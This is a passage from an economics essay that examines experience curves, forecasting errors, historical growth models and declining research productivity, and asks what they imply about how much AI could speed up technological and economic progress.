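$$Z(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} Q_0\,e^{rs}\,ds = \frac{Q_0}{r}\,e^{rt}$$

Cumulative production also grows at rate $r$. Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$c(t) = c_1\left(\frac{Q_0}{r}\right)^{-w} e^{-wrt}$$

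This is Moore's law with $k = wr$. As long as production grows exponentially, both rules fit the cost data equally well, and we can't determine which is right by collecting more of it.

Real production is less steady than that, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the identity still holds closely. For solar panels, cumulative production grew 31.8% a year and the exponent $w$ was 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. Multiplying the growth rate by the exponent gives a price fall of 12.1% a year, the same as the measured fall. Adding up production over many years smooths out its booms and slumps. For polyester fibre, for example, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 13 percentage points for annual production and 3 for cumulative production.

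The two rules' predictions would diverge if AI abruptly changed how much the world produces. Building more factories would speed up improvement under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, which has no term for production.

If automated factories raised solar panel output tenfold overnight, and output then grew at its old rate, Wright's law implies that prices would at first fall ten times as fast as before. The speed-up would shrink to about threefold after a year and 1.2-fold after five years, as cumulative production caught up with the higher output. Prices would eventually be 58% lower than otherwise, a gain equal to about seven years of ordinary progress. Sustaining a tenfold speed-up through production alone would require cumulative production to grow 24-fold every year, which no industry could manage for long.

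Neither equation includes research. If AI led to better designs without any increase in production, the basic version of Wright's law would predict no gain, which is hard to believe. Lower costs also cause some of the increase in production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The Second World War is a better test, because governments ordered a huge increase in weapons production for reasons unrelated to falling costs. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Lafond and others found that accumulated production and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products during the war. If that split held in general, a tenfold increase in the growth rate of production would make progress about 5.5 times as fast. But wartime assembly lines may not be a good guide to other technologies.

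Magee and colleagues looked for a similar relationship between performance and the number of patents, which they used as a measure of inventive effort. Performance followed a good exponential trend over time in all 28 domains, but it had an equally good relationship with patents in fewer than half. In some domains, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not. They conclude that Moore's law better describes progress across a succession of designs, while Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory, which is what Wright studied. The result doesn't show that research effort is unimportant, because patents are only a rough measure of it.

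### Forecasting from past rates

Nagy and colleagues tested the two rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available up to some past year and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew with the length of the forecast. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the result as a typical rise of 2.5 percentage points in the square root of the logarithmic error for each extra year.

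Farmer and Lafond wanted to predict the size of the errors as well. They dropped the 13 technologies that were not clearly improving and modelled the other 53 as random walks with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost, $y$, changes by a constant amount plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift, $\mu$, is the average rate of change, and the standard deviation of the shocks is $K$ (unrelated to the $K$ for ideas above). Shocks are permanent in this model. After an unusually good year, the forecast starts again from the new, lower cost instead of expecting it to return to the old trend line. If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error is

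$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift. The second term eventually becomes larger because a small error in the rate adds up year after year.

For the tests, Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data at a time, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. With six years of data, the formula implies that a typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. The real errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted pace, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted throughout, because good years tend to follow good years. After they added a parameter for this, $\theta = 0.63$, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. They chose that value to fit the errors, but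 they used the same value for all 20 horizons.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 of the technologies. They gave it a large advantage by assuming the forecaster knew future production. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar one.

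### How unusual a tenfold speed-up would be

Farmer and Lafond's model can also show how far a tenfold speed-up lies outside past variation. Their example is solar panels, whose price fell by an average of 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Over ten years, that rate cuts the price to 37% of its starting level, and a rate ten times as fast cuts it by a factor of 22,000.

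With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the model gives a standard deviation of 0.73 for the logarithm of the price ten years ahead. The logarithm should fall by 1 over that period. A tenfold speed-up would make it fall by 10, and the difference of 9 is 12.4 standard deviations. The same calculation gives these results for other horizons.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation of log price | Largest speed-up factor within the 95% range | Distance of a tenfold speed-up from the forecast |
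|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.9 standard deviations |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 9.5 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 12.4 standard deviations |
| 20 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 15.6 standard deviations |

Solar panels could improve more than twice as fast as their historical average for a decade through normal variation alone. A tenfold speed-up would be far outside that range, and it would be more unusual the longer it lasted, because random shocks partly cancel out over time. Solar prices have also fluctuated a lot for a technology that improves at that speed, which makes a speed-up look less unusual than it otherwise would. For transistors, whose price fell by 50% a year, a tenfold speed-up over ten years would be 39 standard deviations from the forecast.

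These distances are too extreme to turn into sensible probabilities. The model assumes the drift never changes, so it measures how far a tenfold speed-up would depart from the past trend, but it can't be used to predict whether AI will cause one. A forecaster who fitted it to data on mechanical calculators in 1940 would not have predicted the arrival of electronic computing.

### Sudden jumps

Technologies occasionally advance much faster than their past trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched historical records for such jumps and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found 68 jumps of more than ten years, in 17 of the trends it examined. A few were far larger. The first nuclear weapons, for example, brought more than a century's worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram.

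The 17 trends had an average of four jumps each (68 in total), but we can't apply that average to technology in general. It leaves out trends without a jump, and AI Impacts looked especially for trends that seemed likely to contain one. The count shows that big jumps are possible, and at most gives an upper limit on how common they are. To estimate their frequency, someone would have to choose trends without knowing their history.

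Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. Ten years of progress in electric motors is a 36% improvement, which one good design might deliver, while ten years of Moore's law is a 32-fold improvement.

A trend that looks smooth can also contain a jump. AI Impacts counts the 1987 discovery of a superconductor that works at a much higher temperature as one of the largest jumps. Yet superconductors, one of Magee's 28 domains, have an apparently ordinary growth rate of 9.5% a year. The exponential curve fits them worse than it fits any other domain, but it still accounts for 73% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data, possibly because a breakthrough affects the performance of the best device long before it affects the average price.

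A single jump worth a century of progress on one measure would meet the definition of a century in a decade for that measure, but the gain would be one-off unless the technology also improved faster afterwards. For many technologies to make a century of progress in the same decade, they would all need such jumps at about the same time or a lasting rise in their growth rates.

### Whether rates rise, fall or stay constant

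Over a decade or two, a technology usually improves at a roughly constant rate. The best evidence comes from another of Farmer and Lafond's tests. Their forecast errors shrank as the amount of past data increased from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as we'd expect if the rates were constant. If rates changed much over time, the older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better.

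They also found a slight tendency for progress to slow down. It tended to fall a little short of forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, although few series are long enough to test this. Individual designs often follow an S-shaped curve, improving quickly and then levelling off. Singh and colleagues argue that this flattening disappears over longer periods because new designs replace the old ones and continue the trend.

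The evidence that technologies improve at constant rates is weaker than the good fit of exponential curves suggests, because almost any steadily rising series looks fairly straight on a logarithmic scale. The records also overrepresent successful technologies, because Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies that had improved, and researchers are less likely to compile a long performance record for one that has stalled. Coal costs about the same today, after inflation, as it did in 1890, and US nuclear power became more expensive as the industry gained experience.

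Most of the series cover less than 40 years, and a constant rate is harder to defend over longer periods. Progress in computing sped up sharply in the 1940s, and the cost of computation on ordinary processors has fallen more slowly since 2005. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. For any single technology, then, the best forecast for the next ten years is its past rate, with a wide margin of error and a slightly greater chance of slowing down than of speeding up.

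## Checking whether economic growth has ever sped up

A technology usually improves at about the same rate for decades, and income per person in the United States has grown steadily for even longer. Since 1870 it has stayed close to a trend of 2% growth a year, apart from a deep fall in the Great Depression and a rebound during and after the Second World War. Over that period Americans gained electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, concludes that none of these appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

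Jones suggests that the inventions may still have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest idea to do so.

Growth must have sped up at some point before 1870. Average US income in 1870 was about $4,000 in today's money. If it had been growing 2% a year for the previous two centuries, it would have been about $76 in 1670, far too little to live on. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts growth in income per person at 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end, a fourfold increase.

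Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown less steadily than income. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon estimates that US TFP grew about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920 and 1.9% from 1920 to 1970. Growth then slowed to 0.6% until 1994, recovered to 1.0% in the decade to 2004, and slowed again to 0.4% in the next. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private business outside farming show average growth of a little under 1% a year from 2019 to 2024, with large swings during the pandemic. By this measure, progress accelerated once, by a factor of nearly 4, and the faster pace lasted half a century. Computers and the internet brought only a partial recovery. Income growth slowed less than TFP growth after 1970, partly because more women took paid jobs.

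Some economists doubt that TFP grows by a constant percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that across countries and periods it rises by a constant *amount*. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2% at first but only 1% after fifty years, when it reaches 200. Looking further back, Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that the yearly gain stayed constant for long stretches and stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, growth rates normally fall, and economists need to explain why the yearly gain occasionally steps up.

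### Population and ideas

World growth has risen far more over thousands of years than US growth has in the past 150. Michael Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If $P$ is population, $g_P$ its growth rate and $g_A$ the growth rate of technology, then

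$$g_A = hP \qquad\qquad g_P = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha} = \frac{h}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

where $h$ is inventiveness per person and $1-\alpha$ is land's share in production. With a land share of one third, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. A straight line fitted to 37 periods gave a growth rate, in percent a year, of 0.524 times the population in billions, with an intercept close to zero. If we extend this line from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, population becomes infinite 36 years later, in 2026. (Three engineers made almost the same calculation in 1960 and chose Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.)

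Kremer didn't expect this to happen. In the fuller version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children. Population growth then falls, while technology can keep improving.

### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long periods of constant growth separated by transitions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used estimates of world output that DeLong (1998) had derived mainly from population figures, and replaced the oldest of them. His preferred model has three modes: hunting, farming and industry. It joins an older mode $x$ to a newer mode $y$ with the formula

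$$C = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

where each mode grows exponentially and $a$ sets how abrupt the transition is. A high value means that the new mode quickly replaces the old one, as farming did hunting ($a = 2.4$). A value near zero means a slow changeover, as from farming to industry ($a = 0.094$).

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
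| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects the slow changeover. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry. Both versions followed the data much more closely than a hyperbola, the curve that Kremer's equation produces. But each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs only two or three.

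Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Farming doubled output 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. At the slower rate, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

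Two ratios are very little evidence for a forecast like this. Hanson added a third, from the growth of animal brains before humans, but brain size isn't a measure of output. The timing is even less certain. When he assumed that each mode ends after a similar amount of total growth, he estimated from farming and hunting that the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Another method gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

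### Acceleration with random shocks

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, went back to continuous acceleration but allowed for accidents of history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output, $Y$, with an equation that in simplified form is

$$g_Y = sY^B + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which people reinvest output in new technology, capital and other inputs, $\delta$ is depreciation, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at each moment. The exponent $B$ determines whether growth accelerates. If $B$ is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If $B$ is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date unless shocks or depreciation prevent it. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows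 its later growth.

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC, when world output was about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The best estimate of $B$ is 0.55, so growth becomes 1.46 times as fast whenever output doubles. Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Raising or lowering the ancient figures to allow for their uncertainty moves this date only to 2043 or 2050.

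The same equation fits income per person poorly. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, or to income in France as a stand-in for the leading economies, the typical simulated history had already exploded by 6600 BC. Actual income barely rose for thousands of years and then took off, and a single smooth acceleration can't easily produce both.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks growth could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. In a version of his model where production uses up natural resources, one simulated economy surged and then fell to nothing.

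### Growth since 1960

All three models imply that growth should have kept rising after 1960. The table compares what they imply for 2020 with what happened.

| Model | Quantity | Implied growth rate in 2020 | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's fitted line | World population | 4.1% | about 1% |
| Hanson's three modes | World output | 5.5% | about 3% |
| Roodman's equation | World output | 6.7% | about 3% |

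Kremer's figure is 0.524 times a population of 7.8 billion. Hanson's model gives industry and farming equal weight in 2020, so the growth rate is halfway between farming's 0.08% a year and industry's 11%. In Roodman's model, without shocks and depreciation, the growth rate is $1/(B \times 27)$, where 27 is the number of years from 2020 until the explosion. Output fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the actual figure for output is a rounded normal rate for recent years.

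The models got the direction of change in growth wrong, as well as its level. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since halved. World output grew about 4.8% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 3.6% from 2000 to 2019, whereas in Hanson's model its growth rises from 3.9% in 1960 to 5.5% in 2020. Roodman used his model to predict a range for each observation from the previous observation, then checked where in that range the actual figure fell. From 1960 on, each observation fell lower in its range than the one before.

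Kremer's fuller model can explain the fall in population growth because it includes the effect of income on births. Hanson's and Roodman's models have no comparable explanation for the slowdown in output. The slowdown covers only sixty years of a 12,000-year series, but those years have by far the best data.

### How much the early data can show

In a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel made the best-known case against the view that growth has accelerated steadily. He argued that estimates of population and output for the distant past are too unreliable to show whether it did. The figures could equally fit slow growth with no clear trend, followed by one large break at the Industrial Revolution.

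Roodman's account of the sources supports much of this. He uses published error ranges of about ±75% for world population in AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Different authors' population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but only because they often copied or adjusted one another's. Output is even harder to estimate. For dates before 1500 without a direct estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population, so the "output" series is mostly a population series. DeLong's method has world income per person rising by about a fifth between AD 1 and AD 1000, while the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show a slight fall. Roodman also found that an estimate of half a million humans in the Stone Age, which Hanson used, seems to rest on an arithmetic error, because the population density and land area in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million.

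Even if we accept the population figures, the acceleration isn't steady. These growth rates come from the estimates that Kremer used.

| Period | World population, millions | Continuous growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 to 50 | 0.07% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
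| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% |

Between 1000 BC and AD 1500 the population grew more than eightfold, and growth was no faster at the end than at the beginning. Kremer used longer periods and found that growth sped up, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. Both sets of figures are correct, so the evidence for acceleration before the modern era depends heavily on where the periods begin and end.

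Kremer also has evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several groups of people for about 10,000 years. By 1500, their technology ranked in the same order as their land area: Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. A random ordering would match with probability 1 in 24. Flinders Island, smaller than any of them, lost its whole population. The pattern fits the idea that more people produce more inventions, but larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's equation predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but the actual figure was 0.36.

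Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replies in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that accelerating growth is still a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the data. He says his conclusions would mostly hold even if Garfinkel were right. If history is a series of separate growth modes, another could follow, and Hanson's forecast for it is at least as dramatic as Roodman's. Karnofsky also argues that the theoretical case for AI-driven growth doesn't depend on ancient population data, although losing the historical support would weaken it somewhat.

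He is right that another break is possible. But forecasters can't tell from a past break when to expect the next one, as with the jump in computing in the 1940s.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tries to explain why growth sped up for so long and then became steady. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the leading economies began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. Growth then settled at a rate that depended on how fast the number of researchers grew and how quickly new ideas became harder to find. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could pay for more AI systems and restore the loop.

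This explanation fits the timing well but leaves the steadiness of growth partly unexplained. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person has not slowed with it. Roodman notes that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In models where output feeds back into every input, growth at a constant rate usually requires one of the model's parameters to take an exact value.

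Economists expect little change. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. The experts saw growth rates only for the twentieth century and no mention of advanced AI, so their answers are better evidence of their default forecast than of what they think AI could do.

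### The same calculation over different periods

We can see how much depends on the choice of period by estimating $B$ from just two growth rates. If output was $Y_1$ when it grew at rate $g_1$, and $Y_2$ when it grew at rate $g_2$, then

$$B = \frac{\ln(g_2/g_1)}{\ln(Y_2/Y_1)}$$

In the estimates behind Roodman's series, world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $79 billion in AD 1. It was about $1.1 trillion in 1870, $2.7 trillion in 1913 and $36.8 trillion in 2000, and it doubled to $73.6 trillion by 2019. The calculation uses the geometric midpoint of output in each period. The last column extends the trend to 30% growth a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

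| Periods compared | Growth rates, per year | $B$ | Growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 and 2000–2019 | 0.04% and 3.6% | 0.54 | in the 2050s |
| 1870–1913 and 2000–2019 | 2.1% and 3.6% | 0.16 | in the 2150s |
| 1950–1973 and 2000–2019 | 4.8% and 3.6% | −0.16 | never |

Starting the data 150 years ago instead of 12,000 years ago delays the predicted explosive growth by a century, and starting it in 1950 rules out explosive growth. US income per person would give a $B$ of about zero, since its growth rate stayed the same while it rose nearly twentyfold. World output did accelerate after 1870, but much of that came from faster population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

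The value for the longest period almost equals Roodman's 0.55, even though the calculation leaves out everything between AD 1 and 2000. His estimate therefore depends heavily on the gap between ancient and modern growth, and a single jump in the eighteenth or nineteenth century would produce the same gap.

Davidson gives the recent trend more weight for forecasts of the near future and the longer trend more for later dates. That seems sensible for a forecaster who knows nothing about what causes growth, but one who has a view on the causes should choose the period that fits it. The past 150 years are the better guide if AI resembles electricity or the computer, and the older record matters more if AI can multiply the way populations once did.

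### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a change had already begun. He modelled an economy in which computers and other capital can increasingly replace labour. If they replace it easily enough, growth accelerates without limit. Before that happens, productivity growth should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, and computing and software should become a growing share of capital. Consumers should also spend a rising share of their money on the products that computing makes cheaper.

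Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not risen, and people did not spend a larger share of their budgets on goods whose prices fell fastest. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be on the order of a century away.

His data end before the recent boom in AI, but one newer series supports the same conclusion. Jones shows that the income earned by computers and related technology stayed between 3% and 4.5% of US output from 1985 to 2025, despite an enormous fall in the price of computing. Tests like these would probably detect a gradual acceleration years before growth reached 30%, but they would give much less warning of an abrupt one because national statistics lag behind new technology.

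## Dividing progress by research effort

Transistor counts have grown at about the same rate since 1971, but chipmakers now do far more research to sustain that rate. The growth rate alone doesn't show the increase in effort. Suppose two technologies both improve by 10% a year, one with a fixed team of researchers and the other with a team that doubles every decade. Charts of their progress would look identical, but if the second team stopped growing, we would expect its progress to slow. To judge how much AI could speed up progress, we need to know how much progress extra research effort has produced in the past.

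The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat the growth rate of a technology as a product:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{research productivity} \times S$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $\dot A$ is its increase per year and $S$ is research effort. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 10% a year, and it now takes 4,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

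Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, so permanently doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption and found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case they examined.

### From budgets to researchers

Companies report what they spend on research and development (R&D), and that money pays for equipment and materials as well as people. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) convert this spending into research effort by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the budget could hire, which they call the effective number of researchers. If a budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while the average income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, effort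 rises from 200 effective researchers to 400.

They divide research spending by wages because pay rises as an economy gets richer, so a company has to spend more each year to keep the same team. The method also allows for differences in talent, as long as pay reflects ability, because a less able researcher on a lower salary adds less to measured effort.

### Moore's law

For chips, Bloom and colleagues took the growth of the transistor count as a steady 35% a year. They measured research effort from the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world. The firms include Intel, Texas Instruments, Samsung and early leaders such as Fairchild. For conglomerates, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors.

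Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the transistor count kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have brought 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 the transistor count would have been doubling every 40 days.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts.

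| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share matching each firm's semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialist firms | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| All research at specialist chip firms, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |

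The lowest estimate allows for firms that moved into work other than semiconductors. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. The figure for Intel alone is misleading because Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's R&D, so its rise in spending mostly reflects the growth of one firm.

These results depend on whether the growth rate of Moore's law changed, not on its exact value. If chip progress has slowed since 2014, as the latest density figures suggest, research productivity has fallen further.

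### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to other parts of the US economy. All rates in the table are continuous. Where a cell has two figures, they are based on different definitions of the relevant research. For diseases, the two definitions are the number of scientific publications and the number of clinical trials. Several of the growth and effort figures follow from other results in the working paper, and the effort figures for crops and medicine are accurate only to about half a percentage point.

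| Case | Period | Average growth per year | Growth in research effort per year | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | −6.8% |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 4% and 8% | −6.2% and −9.9% |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 1.2% | 5% and 8% | −4.4% and −7.3% |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 0.9% | 2% and 4% | −3.3% and −6.1% |
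| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 1% and 6% | +1.3% and −3.4% |
| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | counted in drugs | 6% | −3.5% |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | counted in years of life | 4% and 9% | −0.6% and −5.7% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | counted in years of life | 6% and 10% | −6.1% and −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | counted in years of life | 4% and 7% | −3.7% and −7.2% |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | about 10% | 6.7% | −11.1% |
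| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | about 1.5% | 4.3% | −5.1% |

Research productivity rose over the whole period only for cotton, and only under one definition. In cancer research it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

The figures for firms are the weakest evidence because sales can grow for many reasons besides research, and Bloom and colleagues could follow only 469 firms for three decades. Research productivity in these firms fell faster than effort rose because sales growth slowed, which often happens as companies mature.

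Each field might run out of easy improvements while new fields keep opening up, as electricity and later semiconductors did after steam power. If new fields had fully made up for the decline in old ones, research productivity across the economy would have held steady. To test this, Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with national spending on R&D and other intellectual property, such as software, books and films. Effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while TFP growth fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. (The 20-fold fall that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite treats progress as roughly constant.) The 41-fold fall means that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth from slowing.

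Economy-wide figures could also mislead if the number of products rises along with the number of researchers, because the research behind each product may not have increased at all. The studies of chips and crops make this unlikely, since research effort rose steeply for each product.

### Repeating the calculation

The blog Nintil reanalyzed the chip data because Intel accounts for much of the spending. Intel may have become inefficient while the rest of the industry was doing fine. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold and its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster.

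Nintil then left out the companies that design chips and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work is closest to fitting more transistors onto silicon. Their spending rose 15.6-fold from 1995 to 2015, while the wage rose 1.9-fold, so effort rose 8.1-fold. Nintil matches this to the lowest estimate from Bloom and colleagues, even though that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20. Assuming growth stayed at 35%, research productivity would have fallen 10.5% a year, faster than in the main estimate. Adjusted for consumer prices instead of wages, effort rose about tenfold.

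Nintil also reports that Böeing and Hünermund applied the method to firms in Germany and China in 2020 and found declining research productivity in both. The pattern therefore extends beyond the United States, although firm data from other countries have the same problems as American firm data.

### Percentages or absolute gains

The economist Brad DeLong, whose estimates of past world output Hanson used, objects to the word "harder". In *Must-Read* (2017), he counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. He isn't surprised that a step that large would take 25 times as many researchers, the figure in an early draft of the paper. He also doubts that exponential growth, though easy to write down, should always be the default.

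Measuring progress in absolute terms reverses the Moore's law result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers were producing 1.16 million times as many ideas, and research productivity rose 64,000-fold.

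In a reply printed with that essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They add that if a field makes only steady absolute gains while its research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

DeLong's objection has much less force outside computing, because the choice of unit turns a large fall into a large rise only in a field that grows as fast as chips. TFP growing 1.5% a year nearly triples in 70 years, so a percentage point of growth at the end is nearly three times as large in absolute terms as one at the start. Adjusting for this reduces the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. For corn, the steeper of the two estimates is a 52-fold fall in percentage terms and a fall of about 30-fold in absolute terms.

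Guzey and colleagues also point out that the paper uses inconsistent units. It measures progress in chips and crops in percentages but progress against diseases in years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a roughly steady amount. They argue that if researchers always pick the unit in which past progress looks constant, research productivity will fall whenever effort rises, however good the ideas were. This is a fair criticism of comparing diseases with chips, but the use of years doesn't create the measured decline in medicine, which would be slightly larger in percentages.

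Speed-up factors are ratios of growth rates, so percentage growth is the right measure for judging claims of faster growth. The finding is best read as evidence that sustaining a given growth rate takes more and more research. It doesn't imply that individual ideas have become worse or rarer.

### Relevance, talent and duplication

Guzey and colleagues try to explain away the 18-fold rise in chip research. They start from the lowest estimate, an 8-fold rise, and halve it by assuming that more semiconductor research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors. They then assume that the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas because software companies have attracted the most gifted engineers. This removes the remaining rise. Finally, they assume that ageing, bureaucratic companies make research twice as difficult, so the effort needed to sustain Moore's law appears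 to have halved.

Only the first of these adjustments uses data on chip research. The talent adjustment extrapolates from studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those just inside the top 1%. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant, and Bloom and colleagues make the same point in their reply. Bureaucracy would also lower research productivity, so adjusting for it doesn't show that productivity held steady.

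The concern about talent is still reasonable, because pay doesn't track ability closely. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as a Hewlett-Packard engineer in 1976, when the average for male graduates was about $20,500. If the best engineers left for other industries, dividing by wages would miss most of the loss of talent. The fall in research productivity for chips could plausibly be 4-fold instead of 18-fold, but it is hard to believe that the error is large enough to eliminate the fall entirely.

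Bloom and colleagues consider two other sources of error. Their records may miss some early research, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. Chipmakers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, but that would raise their measured research productivity, so it can't explain the fall.

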